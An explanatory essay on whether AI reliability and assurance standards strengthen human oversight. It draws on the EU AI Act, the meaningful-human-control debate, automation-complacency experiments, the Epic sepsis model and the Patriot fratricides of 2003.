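# How assurance and reliability standards affect human oversight of AI systems

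## What do reliability standards require, and what does human oversight need?

Human oversight of an AI system means that people monitor the system and have the power to question, correct, override or stop it. The person who does this, the overseer, might be a radiologist who reviews a program's reading of a scan, a clerk who can reject a benefits decision proposed by software, or an officer who can call off a drone. Governments, companies and armed forces usually demand two different things, oversight and evidence that the system works. For the evidence, they want developers to test the system, document the results and sometimes reach a set score.

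People disagree about whether reliability standards help human oversight, though the two seem complementary. Some hold that stricter standards for the machine give the overseer more real control over it. Others hold that they mostly raise the cost of beneficial systems and delay their use. They disagree partly because lawyers, engineers and philosophers use words like "reliable" and "control" in different senses.

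### Reliability, robustness and assurance

*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive on AI in US defence and intelligence that President Donald Trump signed that June, defines reliability as a system's ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". It defines robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance when circumstances vary, including outside the intended operating conditions. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's actions and their consequences, and to take corrective action.

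The international vocabulary is similar but not identical. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a framework for managing AI risk. Its chapter on what makes a system trustworthy, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), takes its wording from an international specification, ISO/IEC TS 5723, and adds that reliability holds "for a given time interval". This matters because a system that passes its tests in March may do badly in September if the cases it handles have changed. On robustness, NIST adds that a system should keep potential harm to people low when it operates in an unexpected setting.

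A program that finds tumours on scans is reliable if it reads images from one make of scanner correctly year after year. It is not robust if its performance collapses when the hospital buys a different scanner. Even a reliable and robust program lacks controllability if doctors cannot see or reverse its output.

Assurance is one of the memorandum's four policy pillars, but the memorandum does not define it. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* traces the term to accountancy and describes assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy a system is. NIST's glossary describes the result of that activity, "grounds for justified confidence" in a claim. If we combine the two, assurance means gathering, checking and communicating evidence that a system meets stated requirements. Much of that evidence comes from test and evaluation, the trials and analysis an organisation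 uses to establish how a system performs before and after fielding. Developers may also assemble a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

Reliability is a property of the system itself, while assurance concerns what people know about it. A system can work well even if no one has shown that it does, and a system with extensive documented test results can still work badly.

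### What a rule can demand

People use "reliability standards" loosely for different kinds of rules. Some require the system to show a stated level of performance before or during use, which is a reliability requirement in the strict sense. Others impose duties of evidence and process, such as testing the system, recording the results, telling buyers how accurate it is and monitoring it after release. Developers can meet all these duties with a mediocre system, as long as they report its performance honestly. Still others require controls in the product, such as a stop function, an override or a display that shows the overseer what the system is doing, though these don't directly affect how often the system errs.

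"Stricter standards" can mean requiring a stop button on an untested machine or requiring a test report on a machine that nobody can stop. The difference matters for any argument about control, because the stop button lets an overseer intervene, while the report only shows how the machine performed in tests.

The European Union's AI Act combines all of these demands but sets few thresholds. Its heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring, credit and policing, and AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. *Article 15* requires providers of these systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain it throughout the system's life. The article sets no numerical minimum. Providers must instead declare the system's level of accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use, while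 the European Commission encourages the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise when they interact with people or other systems. Providers can improve resilience through measures such as backups and fail-safe plans. They must also protect systems against attackers, such as those who poison the training data or craft inputs that cause the model to make mistakes.

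The EU AI Act's *Article 14* deals with the people. Providers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in particular risks that persist after providers have met the Act's other requirements. The measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, and as far as is "appropriate and proportionate" they must enable the overseer to:

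- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much;
- interpret that output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces;
- intervene, or bring it to a safe halt with a "stop" button or something similar.

When a system identifies someone from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before the organisation acts on it. Systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum are exempt where the double check would be disproportionate under EU or national law. After a postponement, both articles apply from December 2, 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products.

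An overseer can hardly understand a system's limitations without some figure for how often it goes wrong. The accuracy declaration under Article 15 is one possible source of that figure.

### Meaningful human control

The usual phrase in military debates is "meaningful human control", coined by Article 36, a British non-profit whose name has no connection with the AI Act. In March 2013 a UK defence minister, Lord Astor, promised parliament that weapons would always operate under human control. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) compared that promise with a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note. According to the note, an unmanned aircraft that fired based on its own sensor data could be "entirely legal", provided its control system properly assessed the principles of the laws of war. Somebody always sets a mission's parameters, so a promise of "human control" alone rules out very little.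 The group therefore asked for meaningful control over each attack: adequate information for the operator, a positive human action to start the attack, and accountability for the outcome.

Article 36 (2016) later gave the reasoning in a background paper by its managing partner, Richard Moyes, for a UN meeting of experts. It rests on the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all, and that a person who presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, has no substantive control. By 2016 people were already using the phrase "meaningful human control" without its ending, "over individual attacks". *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), had pointed out that the shortened phrase could refer to control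 over a whole weapon system, its critical functions or a single strike.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offer a fuller, philosophical theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They agree that mere presence "in the loop" is not control, and propose two necessary conditions for it. One, which they call tracking, is that the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans behind it and to the relevant facts around it. Their example of failure is an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It gave good results, but a husky in the snow would have fooled it. They add that since no real system responds perfectly, someone may have to set a threshold for how much reliability counts as tracking.

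The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do and recognises that others may hold them responsible for it. Nobody meets this condition if a weapon's programmers know its limits but regard its use as the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Neither condition requires a person to approve every action as it happens, whereas some critics of autonomous weapons insist on a human decision close in time to each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also meant their account to apply to other systems, such as self-driving cars.

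Meaningful human control means that a person has enough understanding, time and power to determine what the system does. Its opposite is nominal oversight, which is formally in place but seldom changes an outcome.

### What an overseer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. It identifies four conditions that a person must meet to reduce risk rather than be an overseer in name only.

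The overseer needs causal power, meaning an available action that really alters the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for software that assesses university applicants, the freedom to disregard its recommendation may be enough. A broken stop button does not count, and neither does an objection that the organisation ignores by default. The overseer also needs epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to see that a risk is coming and which action would avert it. The third condition is self-control, the ability to decide on an action and follow through. Exhaustion or boredom can destroy it. Watching over a fleet of autonomous vehicles, for example, may be so uneventful that a normal, well-meaning person's mind wanders. The last condition is fitting intentions. A recruiter, for example, may have to correct unfairness in hiring software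 while also inviting only the best candidates, and these duties conflict when the software makes the disadvantaged candidates look weaker.

On this account, oversight can be more or less effective, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how effective it must be for a given use. They also argue that causal power, knowledge and self-control together make up moral responsibility, so it is unfair to blame an overseer who lacks one of them. Of the four conditions, Article 14 of the AI Act covers power and knowledge reasonably well but contains little on intentions. It also omits the system's inputs, which an overseer may need to understand as much as the outputs. Working conditions matter too, since an overseer who must file a report after each override may stop overriding. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) has since applied the four conditions to the design of oversight jobs,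 linking self-control to a stimulating task and to the overseer's autonomy.

Reliability is not one of the four conditions, so a reliability standard can improve oversight only by helping to meet one of them, most obviously by letting the overseer know when to doubt the machine.

### The two positions, and what they leave out

Article 36 holds that reliability strengthens control. Its 2016 paper puts "predictable, reliable and transparent technology" first among the elements of control, ahead of accurate information, timely human judgement and accountability. For Article 36, controlling a weapon means getting the outcome the commander intends, which requires some ability to predict what the weapon will do in its surroundings. Users can't predict a machine that fails erratically, however many controls it has. Reliability also includes failing safely, so that even a breakdown stays within bounds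 the user can accept. A rule that makes developers establish how a system behaves, and hold it back until it behaves well, would then give overseers a predictability that training them could not. Supporters can add that standards need not slow adoption. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* presents assurance as a source of confidence that encourages adoption.

The White House takes the opposing view, that such requirements have mainly burdened useful systems. The memorandum blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI and made it hard for troops to get the most advanced technology. The strongest form of this argument is that delay does harm. If AI protects soldiers and makes operations precise enough to spare civilians, as the White House maintains, then each month of review leaves both less protected. Rivals meanwhile field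 autonomous systems with little regard for human oversight, according to the memorandum, so delay favours the least careful. Certification is also not the only safeguard, since commanders already answer for what happens under their command. The British doctrine note of 2011, which Article 36 quotes, supports the complaint about burden, predicting that testing and certifying the software of an autonomous armed aircraft would be "extremely expensive as well as time consuming".

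The same memorandum still requires AI to be reliable, robust and controllable and calls for rigorous testing, although Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift from prioritizing cautious governance to prioritizing fast adoption. Both sides want reliable systems. They disagree about whether the evidence a requirement produces changes what overseers can do, and whether that change justifies the delay.

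Both arguments also tend to treat the overseer's behaviour as fixed, but people check a system less when it usually works, which researchers call automation complacency. A related problem, automation bias, is following a system's advice, or relying on the absence of a warning, against other available evidence. Sterz and colleagues note that this bias is especially likely with a reliable, high-performing system, because it is then rational to attend to other tasks, and a long run without trouble can lead to "learned carelessness".

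Some invented figures show why this complicates the dispute. Suppose a system makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases and its overseer catches 80 of them, so 20 get through. A stricter standard cuts the errors to 10, but the overseer relaxes and catches only 3, so 7 get through. The public is better off, but the catch rate, the share of errors the overseer detects and corrects, has fallen from 80 to 30 per cent, and by that measure the overseer has less control. The ideal is calibrated reliance, in which the overseer relies on the system where it is dependable and checks it where it is not.

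Regulators and buyers can accept oversight in place of reliability, or the reverse, although the debate tends to treat rules on the two as separate. For example, a system that nobody has shown to work may go into use because a person will be watching it. Sterz and colleagues report the criticism that oversight can legitimise imperfect systems. They also report the irony that organisations adopt AI to improve on human experts, then rely on those experts to catch its mistakes. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, discuss the military version, "nominal human control", in which the human is there mainly to satisfy policy or to serve as a "moral crumple zone" that absorbs the blame. This person has too little time, understanding or influence to affect what the system does. By the reasoning of Sterz and colleagues, they are not morally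 responsible for the result, though an inquiry may well still name them.

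## How can a reliability requirement strengthen human control?

A reliability requirement might strengthen human control by making an AI system's behaviour more predictable, showing people where it fails, keeping its alarms accurate enough to be worth reading, or giving someone grounds to refuse to deploy it. The evidence is much stronger for some of these effects than for others.

### Predictable behaviour

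Predictability matters most when nobody can intervene later. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) criticises a 2014 definition of control from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts, that would require a commander to have full awareness of the target area and a quick way to abort the attack. Nobody who fires a catapult has either, and a pilot can't recall a "fire and forget" missile, yet most people would say the pilot is in control. Horowitz and Scharre explain that trained operators know beforehand how the weapon will behave in certain environments and where its limits lie. They therefore count design, testing and training as one of three components of meaningful human control, alongside conscious, informed decisions and enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful.

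On this account, a pilot who cannot stop a missile after launch controls it through what they learned about it beforehand. The less an overseer can intervene during use, therefore, the more their control depends on earlier evidence about the system. If the missile behaves differently in war than it did in trials, the pilot cannot correct it.

Predictability is not quite the same as reliability. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), reviewed research on how people come to depend on machines. They report that a small fault with unpredictable results affected operators' trust more than a large but constant fault, because operators could find a way to cope with the constant one. People even relied on faulty automation if they knew about the fault in advance. Similarly, a kitchen scale that always reads 50 grams too high is easier to use than one that is right 95 per cent of the time and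 wildly wrong otherwise. A requirement that counts only how often a system errs could reject the first scale and accept the second.

In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for UNIDIR, Holland Michel (2020) pairs predictability with understandability, meaning that a military AI system should do what people expect, and for reasons they can understand. People use those reasons to predict how the system will behave in cases nobody has tested. For example, an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture had a good record, but anyone who knew it relied on snow could have foreseen its failure.

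The argument is weakest in its step from missiles to machine learning. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the two. The Israeli Harpy, a radar-seeking munition from the late 1980s, behaves predictably because its tracking function is simple. The performance of a weapon built on modern AI can drop sharply outside its training data, sometimes because of changes a person would consider irrelevant, and it can drift after deployment. If developers train a system on many landscapes but validate it only in temperate Europe, it may do badly in the tropics. If they keep tuning it to pass the European trials, it may do worse in the tropics than it would have without the tuning.

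A requirement can guard against this by demanding trials in varied conditions or by limiting use to the conditions tested. Article 36 goes further and wants states to prohibit systems that their operators can't effectively understand. It argues that a commander has to know which objects a weapon will treat as targets, including objects that nobody meant it to hit.

### Knowing where the system fails

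Overall accuracy is a poor guide to which outputs an overseer should check. Lee and See distinguish three ways in which trust can match a machine's abilities, and calibrated reliance needs all three. Trust has good calibration when its level corresponds to what the machine can do. It has good resolution when a large difference in ability produces a large difference in trust. It has good specificity when people trust a particular function in a particular situation, not just the machine as a whole.

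An invented example shows how specific reliability results can help a human reviewer. Suppose a hospital's program reads 1,000 scans and makes 50 errors, and a radiologist has time to recheck 200 scans and spots every error in them. If the radiologist knows only that the program is 95 per cent accurate, they have no reason to choose one scan over another, and a random 200 will contain about 10 of the errors. But suppose earlier trials showed that the program is weak on images from a new scanner, which produced 200 of the 1,000 scans and accounts for 42 of the errors. By rechecking those 200, the radiologist catches 84 per cent of the errors instead of about 20 per cent, with the same program and the same hours of work. The improvement comes from reporting results by scanner, because a higher pass mark for overall accuracy would not have shown which scans to recheck.

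Experiments in Lee and See's review support the idea. Training improved air traffic controllers' trust in decision aids whose reliability varied with the situation. When pilots knew that a display predicting aircraft paths was only partly reliable, they divided their attention more appropriately between the prediction and the raw data. In another task, researchers used brightness to show how reliable each source of information was, and participants gave the reliable sources more weight.

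These were narrow aids, mostly in simulated tasks, and people learned about the aids' reliability during training or from the screen. Any effect of the EU AI Act's accuracy declaration on behaviour depends on whether the employer passes it on and whether the declaration gives separate figures for the kinds of case the overseer will meet. Lee and See recommend showing users the automation's past performance and how it depends on the situation.

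Testing also reveals only the failures that testers provoke. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* gives an illustration. Soldiers can watch for a targeting camera mistaking trees for civilians if trials have shown that it might. But if an infrared sensor takes a cluster of hot radiators for people, and this never happened in trials, soldiers have no reason to doubt it until the shooting is over. Holland Michel, in announcing a 2021 report for UNIDIR, called the failure modes of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". A list of known faults can't cover such failures. A record of the conditions tested is more useful here, because it at least lets an overseer notice when the system is operating outside them.

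### Alarms worth reading

Many systems raise an alarm and leave a person to check it. When the target is rare, even a modest false-alarm rate means most alarms are false. Suppose 100 of 10,000 cases are real and a detector finds 90 of them. If it also raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of the other 9,900 cases, the overseer gets 990 false alarms along with the 90 true ones. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the overseer gets 99 false alarms.

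| | 10% false-alarm rate | 1% false-alarm rate | Machine that never raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| False alarms | 990 | 99 | 0 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 8% | 48% | none raised |
| Share of all cases judged correctly | 90% | 98.9% | 99% |

If each check takes ten minutes, the lower false-alarm rate cuts the work from 180 hours to about 32. An overseer who dismisses alarms unread will also be right only about half the time, compared with 92 per cent of the time at the higher rate. Hospital staff speak of alarm fatigue when so many alarms are false that people respond late or not at all.

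A machine that never raises an alarm is useless, yet the last column shows it classifying more cases correctly than either detector. A reliability requirement for a warning system therefore has to set the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately, and specify how common the real cases are.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) met this difficulty with Conflict Probe, a program that warns air traffic controllers up to 20 minutes ahead that two aircraft may come too close. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis et al., 2012) examined whether the program was accurate enough to help, scoring the same warnings in two ways. The score was comfortably high enough when the program got credit for every pair of aircraft in the test set that it had correctly given no warning about. It was too low without credit for those pairs, many of which no controller would have worried about.

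Two equally accurate aids can also affect people very differently. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) gave students a simulated flying task and an automated aid that monitored for system failures. Some had an aid that caught every failure but raised many false alarms, and others had one that raised no false alarms but missed most failures. Both aids were right 60 per cent of the time. False alarms made students less ready to act on an alarm and less willing to trust the aid's silence, while misses affected only their trust in its silence. Rein and colleagues compared performance with each aid to that of students with no aid, measuring the difference in standard deviations, where 0.8 counts as a large effect. The aid prone to false alarms lowered performance by 2.2 on one measure and 2.4 on another. The aid prone to misses lowered one measure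 by 1.0 and raised the other by about 0.4, but neither change was statistically significant.

Across a dozen experiments, however, Rein and colleagues found no dependable relationship between the share of alarms that were true and how much an aid helped. The link with the false-alarm rate was weak, and it changed direction when they removed four extreme results. In one visual search experiment, people did much better with the aid than without it, even though only 23 per cent of its alarms were true. Searching was their only task, so checking false alarms probably did little to hurt their performance, whereas Dixon's students also had to fly an aircraft. The case for limiting false alarms is therefore strongest where overseers are busy and each check is slow, as on a hospital ward.

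In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large US supplier of medical records software, had sold the model to hospitals, and hundreds of them used it with little independent evidence of how well it worked. Wong and colleagues ran it on the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, of which 2,552 (7 per cent) involved sepsis. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

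At the alert threshold Wong and colleagues examined, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays, 18 per cent of the total. Only 843 of these (12 per cent) involved sepsis, and the model missed another 1,709 sepsis cases. Doctors had already started treatment for many of the cases it caught. It found 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, about one for every 38 stays it flagged. Wong and colleagues warned of alert fatigue, but they measured the burden of alerts, not how staff responded, so the fatigue is an inference.

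Epic disputed the findings, saying that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. In October 2022 the health news outlet STAT reported that the company had overhauled the model and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data first, so the 2021 figures describe an old version. Still, hospitals were using the model before the independent test was done.

### Grounds to refuse

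A minimum reliability score gives control to people other than the overseer. An engineer or a nurse who thinks a system is not ready can then answer pressure to meet a deadline with a test result and a rule, not just an opinion. Whoever wants to go ahead must justify it. This happens before the system is used, when refusing it is easiest. Once it is in use, the overseer can usually override individual outputs but can rarely reject the whole system.

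A reliability requirement is worth having because a poor aid can be worse than none. Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, gathered 16 studies that compared people working alone with people using an imperfect aid. In all of them, users could see the raw data and knew the aid made mistakes. Wickens and Dixon scored each of 35 comparisons by whether the aid had significantly improved performance, significantly worsened it or made no clear difference, then fitted a line relating the scores to the aid's reliability. The line crossed from harm to benefit at 70 per cent reliability, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 63 to 77.

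*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* notes that when an aid's reliability falls below about 75 per cent, people may keep depending on it instead of ignoring it, even when they would do better without its advice.

The 70 per cent figure is less certain than its frequent use suggests. It comes from scoring results by statistical significance, so it depends on how many participants each study had. Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis using effect sizes from 34 comparisons in 12 studies, and estimated the crossing point between harm and benefit at 65 per cent, with an interval from 39 to 72. Reliability accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in how much aids helped. All the harmful effects in their data came from two studies by one research group, and without those studies there would be no crossing point. More reliable aids tend to help people more, but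 regulators can't derive a universal minimum from this evidence.

Holding back a system is straightforward when a test has an agreed pass mark, but someone first has to justify the mark. The FAA's experience with Conflict Probe shows that this can be difficult. Controllers complained that the tool raised too many nuisance alerts, and the agency displayed its warnings only at a secondary workstation. Engineers wanted to move the warnings to the main radar screen, where they might help controllers more but could also distract them. The agency asked what accuracy would justify the move, but Rein and colleagues could not establish a clear criterion and recommended further study with input from working controllers.

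An agreed reliability threshold is also no use if nobody has to act on a failure. The US Army's Patriot air defence batteries can select and engage targets on their own unless an operator steps in. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Scharre cite these deaths as a real example of a weapon malfunctioning and striking a target its operator did not choose, in which case perhaps no one is responsible.

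In *Patriot System Performance* (2005), the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly in the war. The board was not surprised, because many training exercises had shown the same weakness, but it was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Patriot batteries also lacked a good picture of the airspace around them. Their operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

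That procedure suited a war with heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, however, Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. With so many batteries observing so many aircraft, even a very rare error was likely to bring down a friendly aircraft, just as most alarms are false when real cases are rare. The operators had the authority to intervene, but their training gave them little reason to do so.

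The board judged Patriot's defence against missiles a success, so keeping the batteries at home would have meant losing that protection. A binding requirement could have allowed their deployment but obliged the Army to repair the identification system, or to restrict when batteries could fire until it had. Exercises had supplied evidence of the problem, but no rule required the Army to act on it.

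### Reliability or fit?

*From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026), a commentary by the director of a research department at the US Army War College, argues that armed forces should not judge every AI system by its reliability. Pfaff accepts that reliability is a sensible standard for a system that identifies enemy vehicles, since people can in principle verify the answer and retrain the model if it is wrong. But headquarters are starting to use AI to propose plans and assess what an enemy intends. The outcome of a plan is a poor test of the system's advice, because a failed plan may still have been the best available and a successful one may have rested on a spurious correlation. Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. More data and computing power can help with a puzzle, which has a right answer, but a mystery has no right answer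 to score a machine against.

Pfaff also objects that a model's reliability reveals little about the people and tools around it, and cites the argument that the most reliable systems can be the most dangerous because people stop attending to them. The alternative is to judge how well the humans and machines together fit their environment. Representational fit concerns whether they detect relevant information and present it clearly, without creating too much work. Inferential fit concerns whether their explanations are plausible and suited to the context. Adaptive fit concerns whether those explanations support timely decisions and whether feedback improves later ones. Commanders and their staffs would assess all three in every decision cycle, looking for signs that their understanding no longer matches events.

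This does not affect the argument about false alarms, because people can check whether each alarm about sepsis or a mid-air conflict was true and count the false ones. The argument is also slightly wrong to treat outputs about the future as the ones that are hard to score. The sepsis model and Conflict Probe both make predictions, and researchers have scored both. Wong and colleagues compared the sepsis model's predictions with what later happened to patients. FAA researchers shifted recorded flights in time until they produced enough conflicts, then simulated what Conflict Probe would have warned about. A prediction is testable when similar cases recur and their outcomes become known. Predictions of enemy intentions seldom meet that condition, partly because enemies change their behaviour in response.

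For plans, the objection weakens the case for a pass mark based on correct answers, but some requirements are still useful. Testers can check whether a planning system invents units that do not exist, ignores a stated constraint, or produces a very different plan after a trivial change in its inputs. These checks do not show that a plan is good, but they help a commander predict how the system will behave and decide what to check.

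Judging a system by its fit also has a weakness as a safeguard. Pfaff wants commanders to know whether a system is good enough for a particular mission, place and time, and proposes that they find out by using it. But an assessment that comes only with use can't give anyone grounds to refuse the system beforehand, and it relies on the judgement of the people whom a bad system might mislead.

The more useful part of the proposal is to evaluate people and machine together, which older research on reliability already supports. The experiments behind the 70 per cent figure measured how well people performed with an aid as well as how accurate the aid was. Lee and See similarly distinguish trustworthy automation, which performs well, from "trustable" automation, which people can understand well enough to rely on appropriately. They suggest that a simpler, less capable algorithm may sometimes give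 better results when a person uses it, because the most capable one may be too complex to follow. If a requirement covered only the machine's performance, testers would always choose the more capable, complex algorithm. They would need to include an overseer in the trial to find out which algorithm gives the overseer more control.

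## Does a more reliable system make its overseer less careful?

Even a trial that includes the overseer can go out of date, because people work differently as they get used to a machine. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, where operators have to check a computer that does the work better than they can.

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, doubted that anyone could monitor an automated system well. Experiments had shown that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Operators also become complacent after a long run of acceptable performance. Making them keep a log does not help much, since people can copy down readings without taking them in. If the computer decides faster than a person can and uses more information,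 the operator can't check its reasoning as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

Boredom and trust are separate problems. Operators will tire of watching a machine even if they deeply distrust it, and a well-rested operator who trusts the machine may see no reason to check it. A stricter reliability standard could make both problems worse, because operators would see fewer failures and have better reason to expect none.

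### Experiments on reliability and attention

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. They had 40 people use a PC flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions, and had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those whose routine varied.

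The difference was between automation with steady reliability and automation whose reliability changed. The steady group included people whose automation was consistently poor, so the result does not quite show that better machines make people careless. The effect also disappeared when monitoring was the participants' only task. They then caught failures very efficiently, whether reliability was steady or changing. Still, the result complicates the argument that predictable machines are easier to control, because the steady behaviour that lets people learn a machine's limits may also encourage them to stop checking it.

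In two studies, Bailey and Scerbo (2007), *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, varied a system's reliability while people flew a simulated aircraft by hand and watched several displays for failures. As reliability rose, participants trusted the system more and monitored it less well. At realistic levels of reliability, their monitoring was severely impaired, and it declined further as they gained experience. More demanding displays also made monitoring worse. Bailey's 2004 dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, appears to cover the same studies. The dissertation adds that people who reported more trust in automation and more frequent use of it were poorer monitors overall.

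Systems used in laboratory studies have to fail far more often than the most reliable real ones, or participants would see no failures during the experiment. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* mentions systems that fail once in 10 million hours of use, whose operators tend to underestimate the chance of an error. Such a system would run continuously for more than 1,100 years between failures. Nobody can learn from experience what its failures look like, so its operators may pay even less attention than participants in laboratory studies do.

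A much-cited 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues addressed a related question by combining 18 experiments that varied how much of a task people handed to a machine. The machine's share ranged from gathering information, through analysing it and recommending a decision, to carrying the decision out. According to *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, the meta-analysis found that more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people understood the situation less well and did worse when the automation failed and they had to take over. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The harm seemed most likely once the machine went from analysing information to choosing what to do.

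Those experiments varied the machine's share of the work, not its reliability. They matter for reliability standards mainly because organisations tend to give a machine more to do once it has proved reliable. A hospital might at first let a scan-reading program mark suspicious areas, then, once the program has a good record, let it decide which patients need a biopsy. The doctors could then become less attentive because of the program's new role as well as its low error rate.

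Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces, arguing that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can deduce from simple tasks. A nuclear control room has a crew, procedures and years of training, all of which a student at a simulator lacks. Their argument is a good reason not to base a regulation on a catch rate measured in the laboratory, but a weaker reason to dismiss the pattern altogether, since Bainbridge described much the same thing from industry.

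### Recruiters with better and worse AI

The best-known experiment with a machine-learning system is in Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and choose whom to interview for a software job, judging only by mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so there was a correct answer for every candidate. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned each recruiter no AI, an AI that was right about 75 per cent of the time, one right about 85 per cent of the time, or a practically perfect one. Recruiters knew how accurate their AI was, practised with it on eight applications and earned a bonus for accuracy.

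Recruiters followed the 85 per cent AI in about 74 per cent of cases and the 75 per cent AI in about 53 per cent. Those with the better AI spent about 20 seconds on each application, about the same as recruiters with no AI, while those with the worse AI spent roughly ten seconds more. It seems that the worse AI made recruiters work harder than usual, rather than that the better AI made them less careful.

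Dell'Acqua also concludes that recruiters with the better AI were less accurate, but the evidence for this is thin. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they made the right choice (p was about 0.5). They differed only on a ten-point score that also counted how confident recruiters were, and that difference was borderline significant (p was 0.05 or 0.06).

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, also objects that the instructions gave the two AIs different accuracy figures and described them in different words. For example, one made a "vast majority" of correct recommendations and the other a "large majority", so there is no way to tell whether recruiters responded to the figures or the wording. Collins suspects that the accuracy result would not replicate, but is more optimistic about the results on time and effort.

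The experiment came with a mathematical model of why an overseer might reasonably stop checking. In the model, checking a case takes effort but always gives the right answer, so the overseer checks only when the machine is likely enough to be wrong to justify the effort. The overseer makes no mistakes with a useless machine, because they check everything, or with a perfect one, even though they check nothing. Errors get through in between, when the machine is still sometimes wrong but reliable enough that the overseer stops checking.

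A mistake may have very different consequences for the overseer and the public. For example, a clerk might spend one minute on each check and 20 minutes on paperwork for each missed error. Once the error rate falls below 5 per cent, the clerk saves time by not checking, even if each missed error costs a claimant a month's rent. A reliability standard that pushes the error rate below 5 per cent would then lead the clerk to stop checking, unless the employer also changed the consequences of a missed error for the clerk.

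### Do people still miss the errors of current AI?

Experiments with newer systems show that people miss many of the systems' mistakes. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI coding agent, which writes and changes code by itself. The agent's code was either correct, had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, or had a silent defect that the checks did not catch. Participants readily spotted the faulty code when the checks failed, but they often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

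*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 items on which an AI model had low confidence, where a human check should be most useful. People who saw the model's suggestions adopted them 77 per cent of the time when the model was right and 61 per cent of the time when it was wrong. An overseer can also notice a mistake and be unable to correct it, as people who rejected a wrong suggestion found the right answer only 29 per cent of the time.

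Neither experiment compared a more reliable AI with a less reliable one, so neither replicates Bailey and Scerbo's result. The same mechanism may appear in interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held with 12 regular AI users before their experiment. One user described checking the system's work at first, then leaving it alone after deciding that it did a good job.

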